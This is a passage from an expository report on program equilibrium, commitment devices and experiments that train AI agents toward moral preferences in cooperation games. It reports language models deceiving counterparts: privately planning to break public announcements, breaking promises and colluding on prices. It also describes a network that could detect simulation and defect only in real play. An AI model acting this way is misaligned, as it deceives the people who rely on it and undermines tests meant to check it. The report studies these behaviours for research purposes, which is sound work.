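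The contract has to be public, with no secret terms. If one employer secretly promised her delegate 1.5 units for defecting, he could defect and end up with 3.5, and she would keep 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 as well. Both would do better than if he cooperated, at the expense of the other side.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz replaced the delegates with computer programs. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma has two lines:

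> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
> Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If only one player submits it, it defects, and the other player earns at most 1. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), three earlier works, the earliest from 1984, describe the same program. Such a program needs a copy of its own text for the comparison, but programmers have long known how to write programs that reproduce their own text.

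Binmore's objection to Gauthier was that letting people see each other's characters changes the game. Tennenholtz's result explicitly concerns a different game, in which players choose programs, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium of the original dilemma. Binmore had also considered players who exchange their code before they play, and he still rejected cooperation as irrational.

This works only if the two programs match exactly. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 49), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break the match. So would writing the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Each program would then defect, and two players who both wanted to cooperate would earn 1 each. They could avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, but people who write their programs separately, perhaps years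 apart, cannot.

Imitators can pass looser tests of a program's text. Oesterheld recalls a tournament in about 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study one such program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its method of proof never proves anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

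Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show. This result is much less obvious. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s. Suppose a formal system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. This is surprising because such systems can't, in general, prove that whatever they prove is true. The argument for two FairBots runs as follows.

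1. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.
2. The code of the second program shows that if A is provable, then B is true. The code of the first shows that if B is provable, then A is true.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. Anyone can verify this from the code, and so can the formal system.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B". Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

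The outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. If each one searched for a proof that the other would defect, and defected on finding it, both would defect by the same argument.

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They don't need unlimited time either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Andrew Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that stop after searching proofs up to a certain length. The two programs can have different limits, as long as both are high enough.

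FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would earn it 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against unconditional cooperators, much like the preference MacIntosh proposed for people. This could protect cooperation in an evolving population. Unconditional cooperators earn as much as anyone else among FairBots, so they could become common by chance and give defectors many programs to exploit. They stay rare among PrudentBots because they earn nothing there.

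### Cooperating after a simulation

Running someone else's program is usually easier than proving things about it. But if each program starts by running the other, neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action.

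When two such programs meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. At every level the program has a chance e of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain eventually stops. If e is 0.05, the chain has 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

A program that always defects gains 5 when its opponent happens to cooperate outright and 1 the rest of the time. Its average is 5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e, which is less than 3 if e is below 1/2. A subtler cheat can do better by defecting only occasionally. If it defects with probability q, it earns

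3 + q(3e − 1) − (1 − e)q².

When e is 0.4, constant defection earns 2.6, but a program that defects one time in six earns about 3.02, slightly more than an honest program. No program that defects only some of the time can gain if e is 1/3 or less, so the equilibrium requires e to be no higher than 1/3.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, with simulations taking the place of earlier rounds. A simulated repeated game can thus deter two parties who meet only once from defecting. His program and FairBot also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Because his program copies FairBot's move, it is certain to cooperate if FairBot does, and that is enough for the argument from Löb's theorem to work.

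With three players, the method can run forever because each simulation may start two more. If e is 0.1, it has only a one in nine chance of finishing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, fixed this by having each program first draw a random number of imaginary rounds, then simulate the others as if they were at earlier rounds. The simulations always end, because a program at the first round acts without simulating anyone.

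They also worked out which outcomes such programs can sustain. If all the programs can read the same random numbers, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. If each program has only its own random numbers, they can't sustain some of these outcomes. In one example, three pirates would each get 10 gold pieces by cooperating, but no set of programs that learn about each other only by simulation can sustain this. A pirate who defects only some of the time escapes detection too often, and the other two can't coordinate their response.

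Cooper and colleagues also consider a trust game with the same amounts as Akdeniz and van Veelen's, but in dollars. Once trusted, the trustee either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Suppose the trustor's program simulates the trustee's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns it. A trustee whose program keeps the money a quarter of the time passes this test three times in four. He averages $3 when he passes and $2.25 overall, which is more than the $2 an honest trustee gets. If the trustor's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return it, the same trustee averages $1.69, and no other rate of cheating earns more than $2. The trustee's program can be as simple as "return $4". It doesn't have to examine the trustor's program, because only the trustee's honesty is in doubt.

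### Equilibria that nobody would call fair

Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself against hostile opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, this guarantee is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against an opponent that always defects.

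Lopsided bargains can also be equilibria. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program will always defect if she submits any other program, which would leave her with 1. Commitment also produced lopsided bargains in the ultimatum game.

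Readable code lets players enforce a bargain, but it doesn't determine which bargain they make. If each player submits a program that accepts only her own favourite terms, the programs won't match, and both players may get a payoff of 1.

### Agreements with compensation

Two parties can also agree before they play that whoever breaks the agreement will compensate the other. Neither has to read the other's program, because the compensation makes cheating unattractive however the other party makes its decisions. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, summarise earlier evolutionary work on the prisoner's dilemma as showing that such agreements promote cooperation if enforcement is strong enough and the cost of arranging them is small enough relative to the benefit.

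A small model with the same types of player shows what "enough" means. Proposers offer an agreement and lose 0.5 from their payoff to set it up. When two proposers meet, they alternate in taking this loss. Honest acceptors never propose but keep any agreement they accept. Fake committers accept and then defect. Without an agreement, everyone defects.

A fake committer who meets a proposer gets 5 and pays the compensation, while an honest acceptor gets 3. Faking therefore leaves a player worse off than accepting honestly if the compensation is more than 2, which is T − R, the same amount that guilt would have to outweigh. With compensation of 1, a fake committer keeps 4 and the proposer is left with 0.5.

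Even when faking fails, honest acceptors have an advantage because they leave others to bear the set-up cost. They earn 3 from a proposer, whereas two proposers earn 2.75 each. But two acceptors who meet make no agreement and earn 1 each. The population settles at six proposers for every acceptor. Raising the set-up cost lowers the share of proposers. At a cost of 2, which equals the gain from cooperating (R − P), nobody proposes and everyone defects.

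All of this assumes that the cheat pays the compensation. Krellner and Han (2025) observe in *Words are not Wind* that a defector will be reluctant to do so, and that making him pay may take a powerful authority. Their solution relies on reputation, which one-shot interactions exclude. Machines can instead have both parties leave a deposit beforehand with a third party, or with a program that releases it automatically, so that nobody has to pursue the cheat afterwards.

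In larger groups it also matters how many people must sign. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, simulated groups of five in which members could contribute to a common fund. An agreement took effect only if enough members signed it, and signers who then failed to contribute paid a fine. When two signatures were enough, defectors did best by not signing, so they often escaped the fines. When four or five were needed, a defector who wanted the others to contribute had to sign too, and could then be fined. Cooperation was most common under these high thresholds with heavy fines. Light fines did better at sustaining some cooperation when the threshold was in the middle. Players in this model copy their neighbours, so clustering also helps cooperators, which it wouldn't do among strangers who meet at random.

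### What reading the code leaves open

A two-line program is easy to inspect, but many of the machines that might act for people are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of values set in training. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will output. Without a proof, FairBot would defect, even against a network that was going to cooperate.

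Simulation avoids this problem, since one can run a network without understanding it. But it works only if the simulated program can't detect that it is in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues' programs meet this condition by design, because a program cannot detect how many rounds come after its own. A network that could see the date, or check whether money had really arrived, might cooperate in every simulation and then defect in the real interaction. The other side would have no sign that such a network was a mimic until it defected.

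The other side also has to know that the program it inspected is the one that will act, and nothing in the theory ensures this. A dishonest firm could publish Tennenholtz's two lines but run, on its own servers, a program that always defects. Ao and Wu describe the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard under which a software agent provides a card stating its provider, version and capabilities. The card identifies the agent but does not certify the limits on what it will do.

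Smart contracts, programs that run on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, come closer. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) mentions them as a setting for program equilibrium because they can inspect one another. The network's computers all run the same published code, so an owner can't quietly substitute another program unless the code allows changes. But a smart contract controls only what is on the blockchain, so it can hold a deposit but can't make anyone deliver a parcel.

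Some owners won't want to reveal their code at all. Oesterheld gives the example of trading programs, whose owners compete for the same money and would lose by showing rivals how the programs work.

Partial information about an opponent's program can still help, as partly visible preferences did among people. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced the full text of the opponent's program with a belief about which program it might be, formed, for example, by questioning it or knowing which company made it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and evolution in the model also selected more cooperation.

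### Removing an option or making it unattractive

A machine can be a safe partner because it is unable to cheat or because it prefers not to. This difference between a constraint and a preference is easy to miss when both produce cooperation. In Ao and Wu's model, the "moral AI" is constrained, since it can only cooperate. The conditional cooperators are people who can cooperate or defect, but their preferences give them extra utility, b, from mutual cooperation.

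If b is 3, such a person cooperates when she thinks her partner is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same, but she would cheat if the temptation payoff rose from 5 to 7. The constrained machine would still cooperate, whatever the temptation or its expectations of its partner. The partner needs to know only that the constraint exists, not how strong the machine's conscience is.

The constraint also makes trustworthiness harder to mimic, because a selfish person who uses the constrained machine to look trustworthy gives up the option of cheating.

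But a machine that can only cooperate earns nothing from a defector. FairBot avoids this by defecting whenever it lacks a proof that the other side will cooperate. An unconditional constraint is enough in the trust game, since a trustee that must return the money risks nothing by it. In the prisoner's dilemma both sides can cheat, so the constraint has to depend on what the other side will do.

Real constraints also fail sometimes. Ao and Wu find that a slightly unreliable constraint can be more attractive to its user than a perfect one, as long as failures are rare enough that conditional cooperators still respond to it. Those failures can still be fairly frequent. Suppose the machine lets its user defect in four dealings out of ten. A conditional cooperator with b at 3 would still cooperate, because the user's 60 per cent rate of cooperation is above her threshold. The user's material payoff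 would then average 3.8 and hers 1.8, the same as in Oesterheld's lopsided bargain.

When the machine is a neural network, a constraint can sit outside it, in a short program that controls the money and refuses certain payments. This is a great practical advantage, because the other side can check the program even if nobody understands the network. However, the constraint blocks only what its author thought of. A machine that must return $4 might return it a year late. A machine that preferred to deal honestly would see that this was cheating too, but its preference would be somewhere in the network, where the other side can't read it.

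## Experiments with agents trained to have moral preferences

Researchers have tried to give machines a preference for honest dealing by adding guilt to the reward that an agent learns from, or by training language models on the choices a moral player would make. Such a preference could work as a commitment device between strangers only if the agent cooperated when the game really was one-shot, since even a selfish agent may cooperate in a repeated game. The agent would also have to cooperate in games it had not been trained on, and when the reward for cheating was larger. Counterparts would have to be able to detect the preference and respond to it.

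### Guilt as part of the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and comes to repeat those that bring more reward. The designer decides what counts as reward, so it can differ from what the agent collects, just as a person's subjective utility can differ from her material payoff. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published in 1999 to describe people who dislike inequality. An agent's reward is

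its own payoff − α × (how far others are ahead of it) − β × (how far it is ahead of others).

Both distances are averages over the other players. The first penalty is a simple model of envy, and the second of guilt. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent that cheats a cooperator ends up 5 ahead, so cheating is worth 5 − 5β to it. It prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if β is more than 0.4. Guilt never makes it cooperate with a defector, because cooperating would leave it behind.

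Hughes and colleagues put five such agents into two simple video games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more are left, and never grow back where none are left. Agents could also give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50. Because agents ate apples at different times, the formula compared running totals of recent rewards, which every agent could see.

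Selfish agents did badly in both games. Five guilt-prone agents solved Cleanup, with two of them regularly cleaning. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, but one envious agent among five was enough to save the apples because it fined the others for eating too many. The fines wasted much of the group's gains.

Guilt, in the form of a penalty for inequality, stopped helping when the researchers delayed it. They think the penalty gives an early warning to agents that would otherwise struggle to connect eating an apple now with a bare orchard much later. In these games, then, guilt mainly helped agents learn what was good for the group, whereas in Frank's theory it benefits its owner by changing what other people do.

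Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable" and cooperate only if most of the group is guilty too. The evolutionary models predict this when guilt is hidden, as it was here. The agents could see how many apples another agent had recently eaten, but not how much guilt it would feel about eating more. The games were also not one-shot, since a round of Harvest lasted 1,000 steps and the agents learned over many rounds.

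### Moral rewards for language models

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further) with moral rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some rewards depended on the model's action, as in an ethics of duty, and others on the consequences, as in utilitarianism.

The difference matters if others can exploit the model. If an action-based reward subtracts 3 whenever the model defects against a cooperator, then with the payoffs above, defecting against a cooperator is worth 2 and cooperating is worth 3. The model therefore cooperates with cooperators and still defects against defectors. If the reward is instead the sum of both players' payoffs, cooperating brings 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator, and 5 rather than 2 against a defector. This model cooperates with everyone, so a defector can earn 5 against it every time.

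The moral behaviour carried over to other games, but *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these were too similar to the training game to prove much. In a more demanding test, *Pedagogical Games* found that a model fine-tuned only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only if the training game was a repeated public goods game, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Training on two-player reciprocity games, which are closer to the interactions this report covers, did not have this effect.

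### Training a model to be Homo moralis

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model since superseded. The experiment ran 50 sessions of 18 scenarios, covering a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, a trust game and an ultimatum game. The games were one-shot in the sense that each scenario was a separate conversation, so the model could not remember earlier ones and had no reason to expect later ones.

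Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o returned a first mover's cooperation 98 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent among 112 people whom van Leeuwen and Alger had tested with the same games. People cooperated more when they had less to gain from cheating, but GPT-4o hardly responded to the payoffs. It also returned cooperation more often than it expected others to, estimating that only 67 per cent would do so. The points were hypothetical, and raising their stated value from 50 cents to $5,000 made no difference.

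Prompting didn't give GPT-4o consistent preferences. It cooperated a great deal whether it was told to be selfish or to balance self-interest with morality, so Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of it. Each learned from 400 worked examples from the sequential prisoner's dilemma. One set showed what a selfish player would choose, and the other showed what *Homo moralis* would choose. *Homo moralis* gives some weight, k, to what she would earn if her partner acted as she does, and here k was 1/2.

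The table shows how often each kind of player returned a first mover's cooperation in four of the six versions of that game.

| T | R | S | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 10 | 15% | 90% | 0% | 32% |
| 90 | 55 | 10 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90 | 65 | 10 | 31% | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| 80 | 65 | 20 | 29% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The moral version usually cheated in the first row, as the formula implies it should. Two players who cooperate there earn a total of 90, while a cheat and her victim earn a total of 100. Someone who is equally likely to be either player, and who asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does, will therefore prefer a rule of cheating. This preference is a poor conscience for a trustee, but Lu and colleagues trained the model on it correctly.

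In the second row, though, the moral version cooperated every time, whereas *Homo moralis* with equal weights on the two considerations would cheat. Returning cooperation raises the pair's total by only 10, from 100 to 110. The model estimated that 90 per cent of first movers would cooperate, so returning cooperation would lower its own earnings as second mover by 0.9 × 35 = 31.5 on average.

The new preferences carried over unevenly to games that were not in the training examples. In the trust game, the moral version repaid trust 88 per cent of the time. The selfish version repaid it 55 per cent of the time, although a selfish trustee should never repay. It also repaid more often, not less, when the temptation was greater, doing so in about a third of cases when keeping everything would bring it 80 points and in about three-quarters when it would bring 90.

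The problem is clearer in the ultimatum game. In the most unequal variant, the proposer could keep 85 points and offer 15, and a refusal left both players with 10. The selfish agent refused this offer every time, although accepting would have earned it 5 more points. The moral agent refused it 98 per cent of the time, whereas 81 per cent of people accepted. *Homo moralis* should accept any offer in this game and propose unequal splits, but the moral agent always proposed an equal one.

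Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices in a market with two sellers. When the prompt encouraged collusion, ordinary GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, so its cooperativeness would have hurt customers. The moral version charged the least. When the prompt encouraged competition, the moral version charged even less than selfish competitors would in equilibrium. This is good for customers, but the formula implies that a seller who cares about profit should charge the monopoly price, because two sellers who act alike earn the most at that price. The training seems to have taught the model a looser idea of morality than the formula's, which may be more useful but is harder for a counterpart to predict.

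### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lu and colleagues found that two of them, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the games above, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models from four developers, with and without reasoning. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player had 100 points and could keep them or give them to the other player, who would receive double. Each model played 100 times.

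| Developer | Without reasoning | Cooperated | With reasoning | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95% | o1 | 16% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 3% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | The same model with extended thinking | 96% |

The comparison has some weaknesses. OpenAI's two models differ in more than reasoning, so something else in their training could explain part of the gap. DeepSeek's V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without reasoning, cooperated about as much either way. The prompt also described future interaction as uncertain, so the game was not strictly one-shot. Some cooperation could therefore have been a reasonable precaution of the kind Delton and colleagues describe.

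Li and Shirado provide better evidence from a public goods game in which they varied only how much the same model reasoned. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent of the time when it first wrote out 15 reasoning steps. It also contributed much less when asked to reconsider its first answer. In one example, the model's last reasoning step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

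All of these models are now old, but *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6, in a harmony game, where cooperating always gives the higher payoff. Two cooperators get 8 each, two players who choose differently get 7 each, and two defectors get 3 each. The reasoning models cooperated in every round, even at the minimum reasoning effort, while models without reasoning often failed to. GPT 5.2 explained its choice by comparing the payoffs, as a selfish player would.

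These results suggest that reasoning makes models follow the payoffs more closely. It lowers cooperation where cheating earns more and raises it where cheating doesn't. If so, the older models' cooperation was more a habit than a preference, and a reasoning model's conscience would have to be part of the payoffs it compares. But even o1 wasn't consistently selfish. It contributed somewhat more to the common fund when players started with more points, although it then lost more by contributing.

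### Promises between models

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let four models exchange a single word before a stag hunt, and cooperation rose from 0 to 48.3 per cent. Since cheating gains nothing in a stag hunt, the experiment doesn't test whether a model would keep a promise when it could gain by breaking it.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would keep to their public announcements in six one-shot games for groups of three to five. Each model learned what it and the others had announced, then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B, 57 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64 per cent for GPT-5 and 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer generations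 of their models.

The headline figure exaggerates how often the models cheated, because it includes broken announcements that did not harm the group. In one game, for example, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go, so a player who announced that she would stay at home may be able to go without harming anyone. Models broke their announcements 73 per cent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38 per cent of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. In one game of the second kind, five diners split the bill equally. A diner who announces a cheap dish but orders an expensive one gains $3.80, while each of the others loses $1.20.

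The models also had good reason to ignore the announcements, since the researchers had assigned them and had told each model in the prompt to maximise its own payout. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well. Vanberg's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because his participants often kept their own promises but gave little weight to promises made by someone else.

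A second experiment let the models make their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three models play six games over ten rounds and recorded each model's private plan, public announcement and action. Where deception was most common, the models had privately planned to break more than 90 per cent of the announcements they went on to break. The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which produced a gap in earnings in the first round. That round is the closest to a one-shot interaction, although nine more followed.

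Giving a game a moral setting doesn't reliably make models act morally. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated games where earning the most meant doing something wrong, such as breaking a contract. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoff. Promises can also fail when there is no temptation to break them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studied agents that promise things they lack the means to do, a problem that guilt wouldn't fix.

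### Published rules and measured conduct

Developers' published rules for their models require more honesty than the experiments found. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says they should practically never lie to or actively deceive anyone they deal with, even with a white lie. This standard covers sincere statements but not role-play. OpenAI's Model Spec, as of 2025, told its models not to mislead the user by default. In a negotiation, the user is the person the model works for, but the party that needs to trust the model may be on the other side.

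A rule against lying is also narrower than a rule of keeping promises. A model lies if it announces a contribution while privately planning to withhold it, but if it announces one sincerely and later changes its mind, it only breaks a promise. The models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* did not choose their announcements, so a rule against lying would hardly apply. The planned deceptions in *When Agents Lie* conflict with such a rule more clearly, unless the model takes the game for role-play.

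A counterpart can't learn from the wording of a rule how much a model will give up to follow it. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* makes this point about published principles in general, and concludes that regulators should measure conduct in games as well as read documents. These measurements would have to vary the gain from cheating, because a model that follows a rule when a lie is worth $1 may not follow it when a lie is worth $1,000.

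### Why a fair answer may be an imitation

Language models learn from text that includes decades of research and teaching about these games, which often says that people divide money equally and refuse insulting offers. A model can propose an equal split because that is how discussions of the ultimatum game usually go. Li and Shirado add that developers then train models on human feedback, which tends to favour cooperative answers. Li and Shirado did not tell the models that one of their games would be repeated, because they were worried about the effect of published research.

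Some of the results above look more like imitation than a preference. GPT-4o cooperated at almost the same rate whatever the payoffs, which Lu and colleagues think may reflect a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. The version they trained to be selfish turned down low offers far more often than people do. In the harmony game, models without reasoning mostly cooperated with generous partners, but they were probably copying their partners' moves. An agent that cared about its own payoff, its partner's or both would have cooperated with anyone in that game.

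A model that learned honesty by imitation could still be a safe partner, since a trustor only needs to know that it will return the money. But the model may be honest only in situations that resemble textbook games. A model that splits 100 points equally might still exaggerate the quality of a used car, because its training text contains many sales pitches as well as many ultimatum games. Experimenters can test for this by disguising the game or changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong.

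### Whether recognition would make honesty pay

No counterpart in these experiments was told about a model's moral training before acting, so the experiments don't test whether such training can benefit the model's owner. The trust games of Lu and colleagues do show how a trustor could use this information. In one version, each player gets 30 if the trustor keeps her money. If she invests, the trustee can repay her, which gives each of them 60, or keep everything, which gives him 80 and her 20.

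The moral version of GPT-4o repaid every time in this game, and the selfish version repaid 24 per cent of the time. A trustor would get 60 from trusting the moral version and an average of 29.6 from trusting the selfish one, which is slightly less than if she kept her money. If she knew which version she faced, she would trust only the moral one, and its owner would earn 60 while the selfish version's owner would earn 30. If she couldn't tell them apart and the two were equally common, she would trust both, and the selfish version's owner would earn 75.2 on average while the moral version's owner would earn 60.

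A trustor can test a language model more thoroughly than a stranger if she has access to a copy and can be sure that the same model will act in the real interaction. She can have the copy play the game a hundred times and count how often it repays. But the result may hold only for the game she tested. When repaying gave each player 50 and keeping everything gave the trustee 90, the same selfish version repaid 82 per cent of the time.

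## When people delegate to machines that cannot defect

If a machine could not cheat, a stranger would not have to test its preferences. Ao and Wu ask who would choose such a machine to act for them, and how its use would change the number of people with a conscience. They find that the machine makes cooperation possible where people can't see each other's preferences, but that selfish people gain most from it. Conscience therefore becomes rarer, until nobody wants to use the machine.

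In the model, strangers meet at random and play a single prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, whose extra utility b from mutual cooperation makes R + b greater than T. Nobody can see a partner's type, but everyone knows the share of conditional cooperators, x.

Before playing, each person picks one of two AIs at no cost. One, the moral AI, can only cooperate, so "binding AI" is a better name for it. The other lets its user choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player sees which AI the other has picked before anyone with the second AI makes that choice.

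### The two thresholds

Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3, so that mutual cooperation is worth 6 to a conditional cooperator. Suppose first that there is no binding AI. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth p(R + b) + (1 − p)S to her and defecting is worth pT + (1 − p)P. She cooperates if

p ≥ (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S),

which is 1/2 here. Selfish people always defect, so p can't be higher than x. If less than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and earns 1, even when two people meet who would both have liked to cooperate. Above one half, cooperation is possible but not certain, because conditional cooperators may still doubt each other.

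Now suppose the binding AI becomes available, and one conditional cooperator considers using it while everyone else is defecting. Selfish partners will cheat her. Other conditional cooperators will see that her AI has to cooperate and will cooperate with it, because they value that at 6 and cheating at only 5. Using the binding AI is therefore worth x(R + b) + (1 − x)S to her, compared with P if she doesn't. She uses it if

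x > (P − S)/(R + b − S),

which is 1/6. This threshold is lower because her choice now changes what her partner does. Without the binding AI, cooperating with a cooperator means giving up the 5 she could get by cheating him. With it, she gives up only the 1 she would get from mutual defection.

Not every conditional cooperator uses it. If all the others did, only selfish people would still have the free AI. She would then do better with the free AI herself, since she could cooperate with users of the binding AI and defect against everyone else. Between the two thresholds, the share of conditional cooperators who use the binding AI settles at

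1 − (1 − x)(P − S)/(x(R + b − P)).

If x is 40 per cent, this comes to 70 per cent. The remaining conditional cooperators then make up one in six of the free AI's users, and at that proportion they find the two AIs equally attractive.

Selfish people stay with the free AI. One who switched would get 3 instead of 5 from users of the binding AI. He would average 0.5 instead of 1 from users of the free AI, because only one in six of them would cooperate with him.

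### Why selfish people earn more

The table shows average material payoffs, which leave out b.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the binding AI | They earn with the binding AI | They earn with the free AI | Selfish people earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 0.90 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

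A selfish person gets 5 whenever he meets a user of the binding AI, while a conditional cooperator gets at most 3 from anyone. When 40 per cent of people use the binding AI, everyone earns more than the 1 they would earn without it. But selfishness still spreads, because preferences spread according to relative earnings, as is usual in the indirect evolutionary approach. When only 30 per cent use the binding AI, its users earn less than they would if nobody had invented it. They still choose it because they value mutual cooperation at 6, although its material payoff is only 3.

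As conditional cooperators become rarer, users of the binding AI meet fewer people who will cooperate with them, so fewer people use it. In this example, the share of the population using it is (6x − 1)/5, which falls to zero when x reaches 1/6. Everyone then defects and earns 1, so selection stops. People end up cooperating no more than they did before the binding AI existed, and fewer of them want to cooperate.

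The binding AI causes only part of the decline. If 60 per cent of people were conditional cooperators and trusted each other without it, they would earn 1.80 and selfish people 3.40, so the cooperators' share would still fall. That decline would stop at one half, where cooperation breaks down, but with the binding AI it continues to one sixth. A stronger conscience makes the decline larger, because people who value cooperation more will put up with more exploitation. If b were 7, the cooperators' share would fall to one tenth.

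### Hidden choices, faulty constraints and refusals

Ao and Wu then vary three features of the model. In the first variation, each player sees the other's AI only with some probability. If a partner sees the binding AI 80 per cent of the time, a conditional cooperator gains from it only if 0.8 × 6x is more than 1, so the lower threshold rises from 16.7 to 20.8 per cent. Demand for the binding AI disappears sooner, and more people with a conscience remain. Ao and Wu prove this only when the probability is high enough (above one third in the example). Below that, they show only that selfish people never earn less than conditional cooperators.

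In the second variation, the constraint sometimes fails. Rare failures make the binding AI more attractive to its user, so both its use and selection against conscience last longer. If the constraint fails one time in ten, the threshold falls to 15.5 per cent. In the example, the result holds for failure rates below one third. Above that, selfish people may want the binding AI too, since they can use it to look trustworthy and still defect when the constraint fails.

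The third variation lets either player refuse to deal after seeing the other's AI. If either refuses, both get a fixed payoff between S and R, say 0.5, and neither can look for another partner. This permits an equilibrium in which everyone uses the binding AI, refuses anyone who doesn't, and earns 3. A selfish person who switched to the free AI would be refused and earn 0.5. Selfish people and conditional cooperators earn the same in this equilibrium, so the conditional cooperators' share of the population stops falling.

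People with a conscience have no advantage here either. The arrangement would work just as well if everyone were selfish, because the machine and the threat of refusal are enough to secure cooperation.

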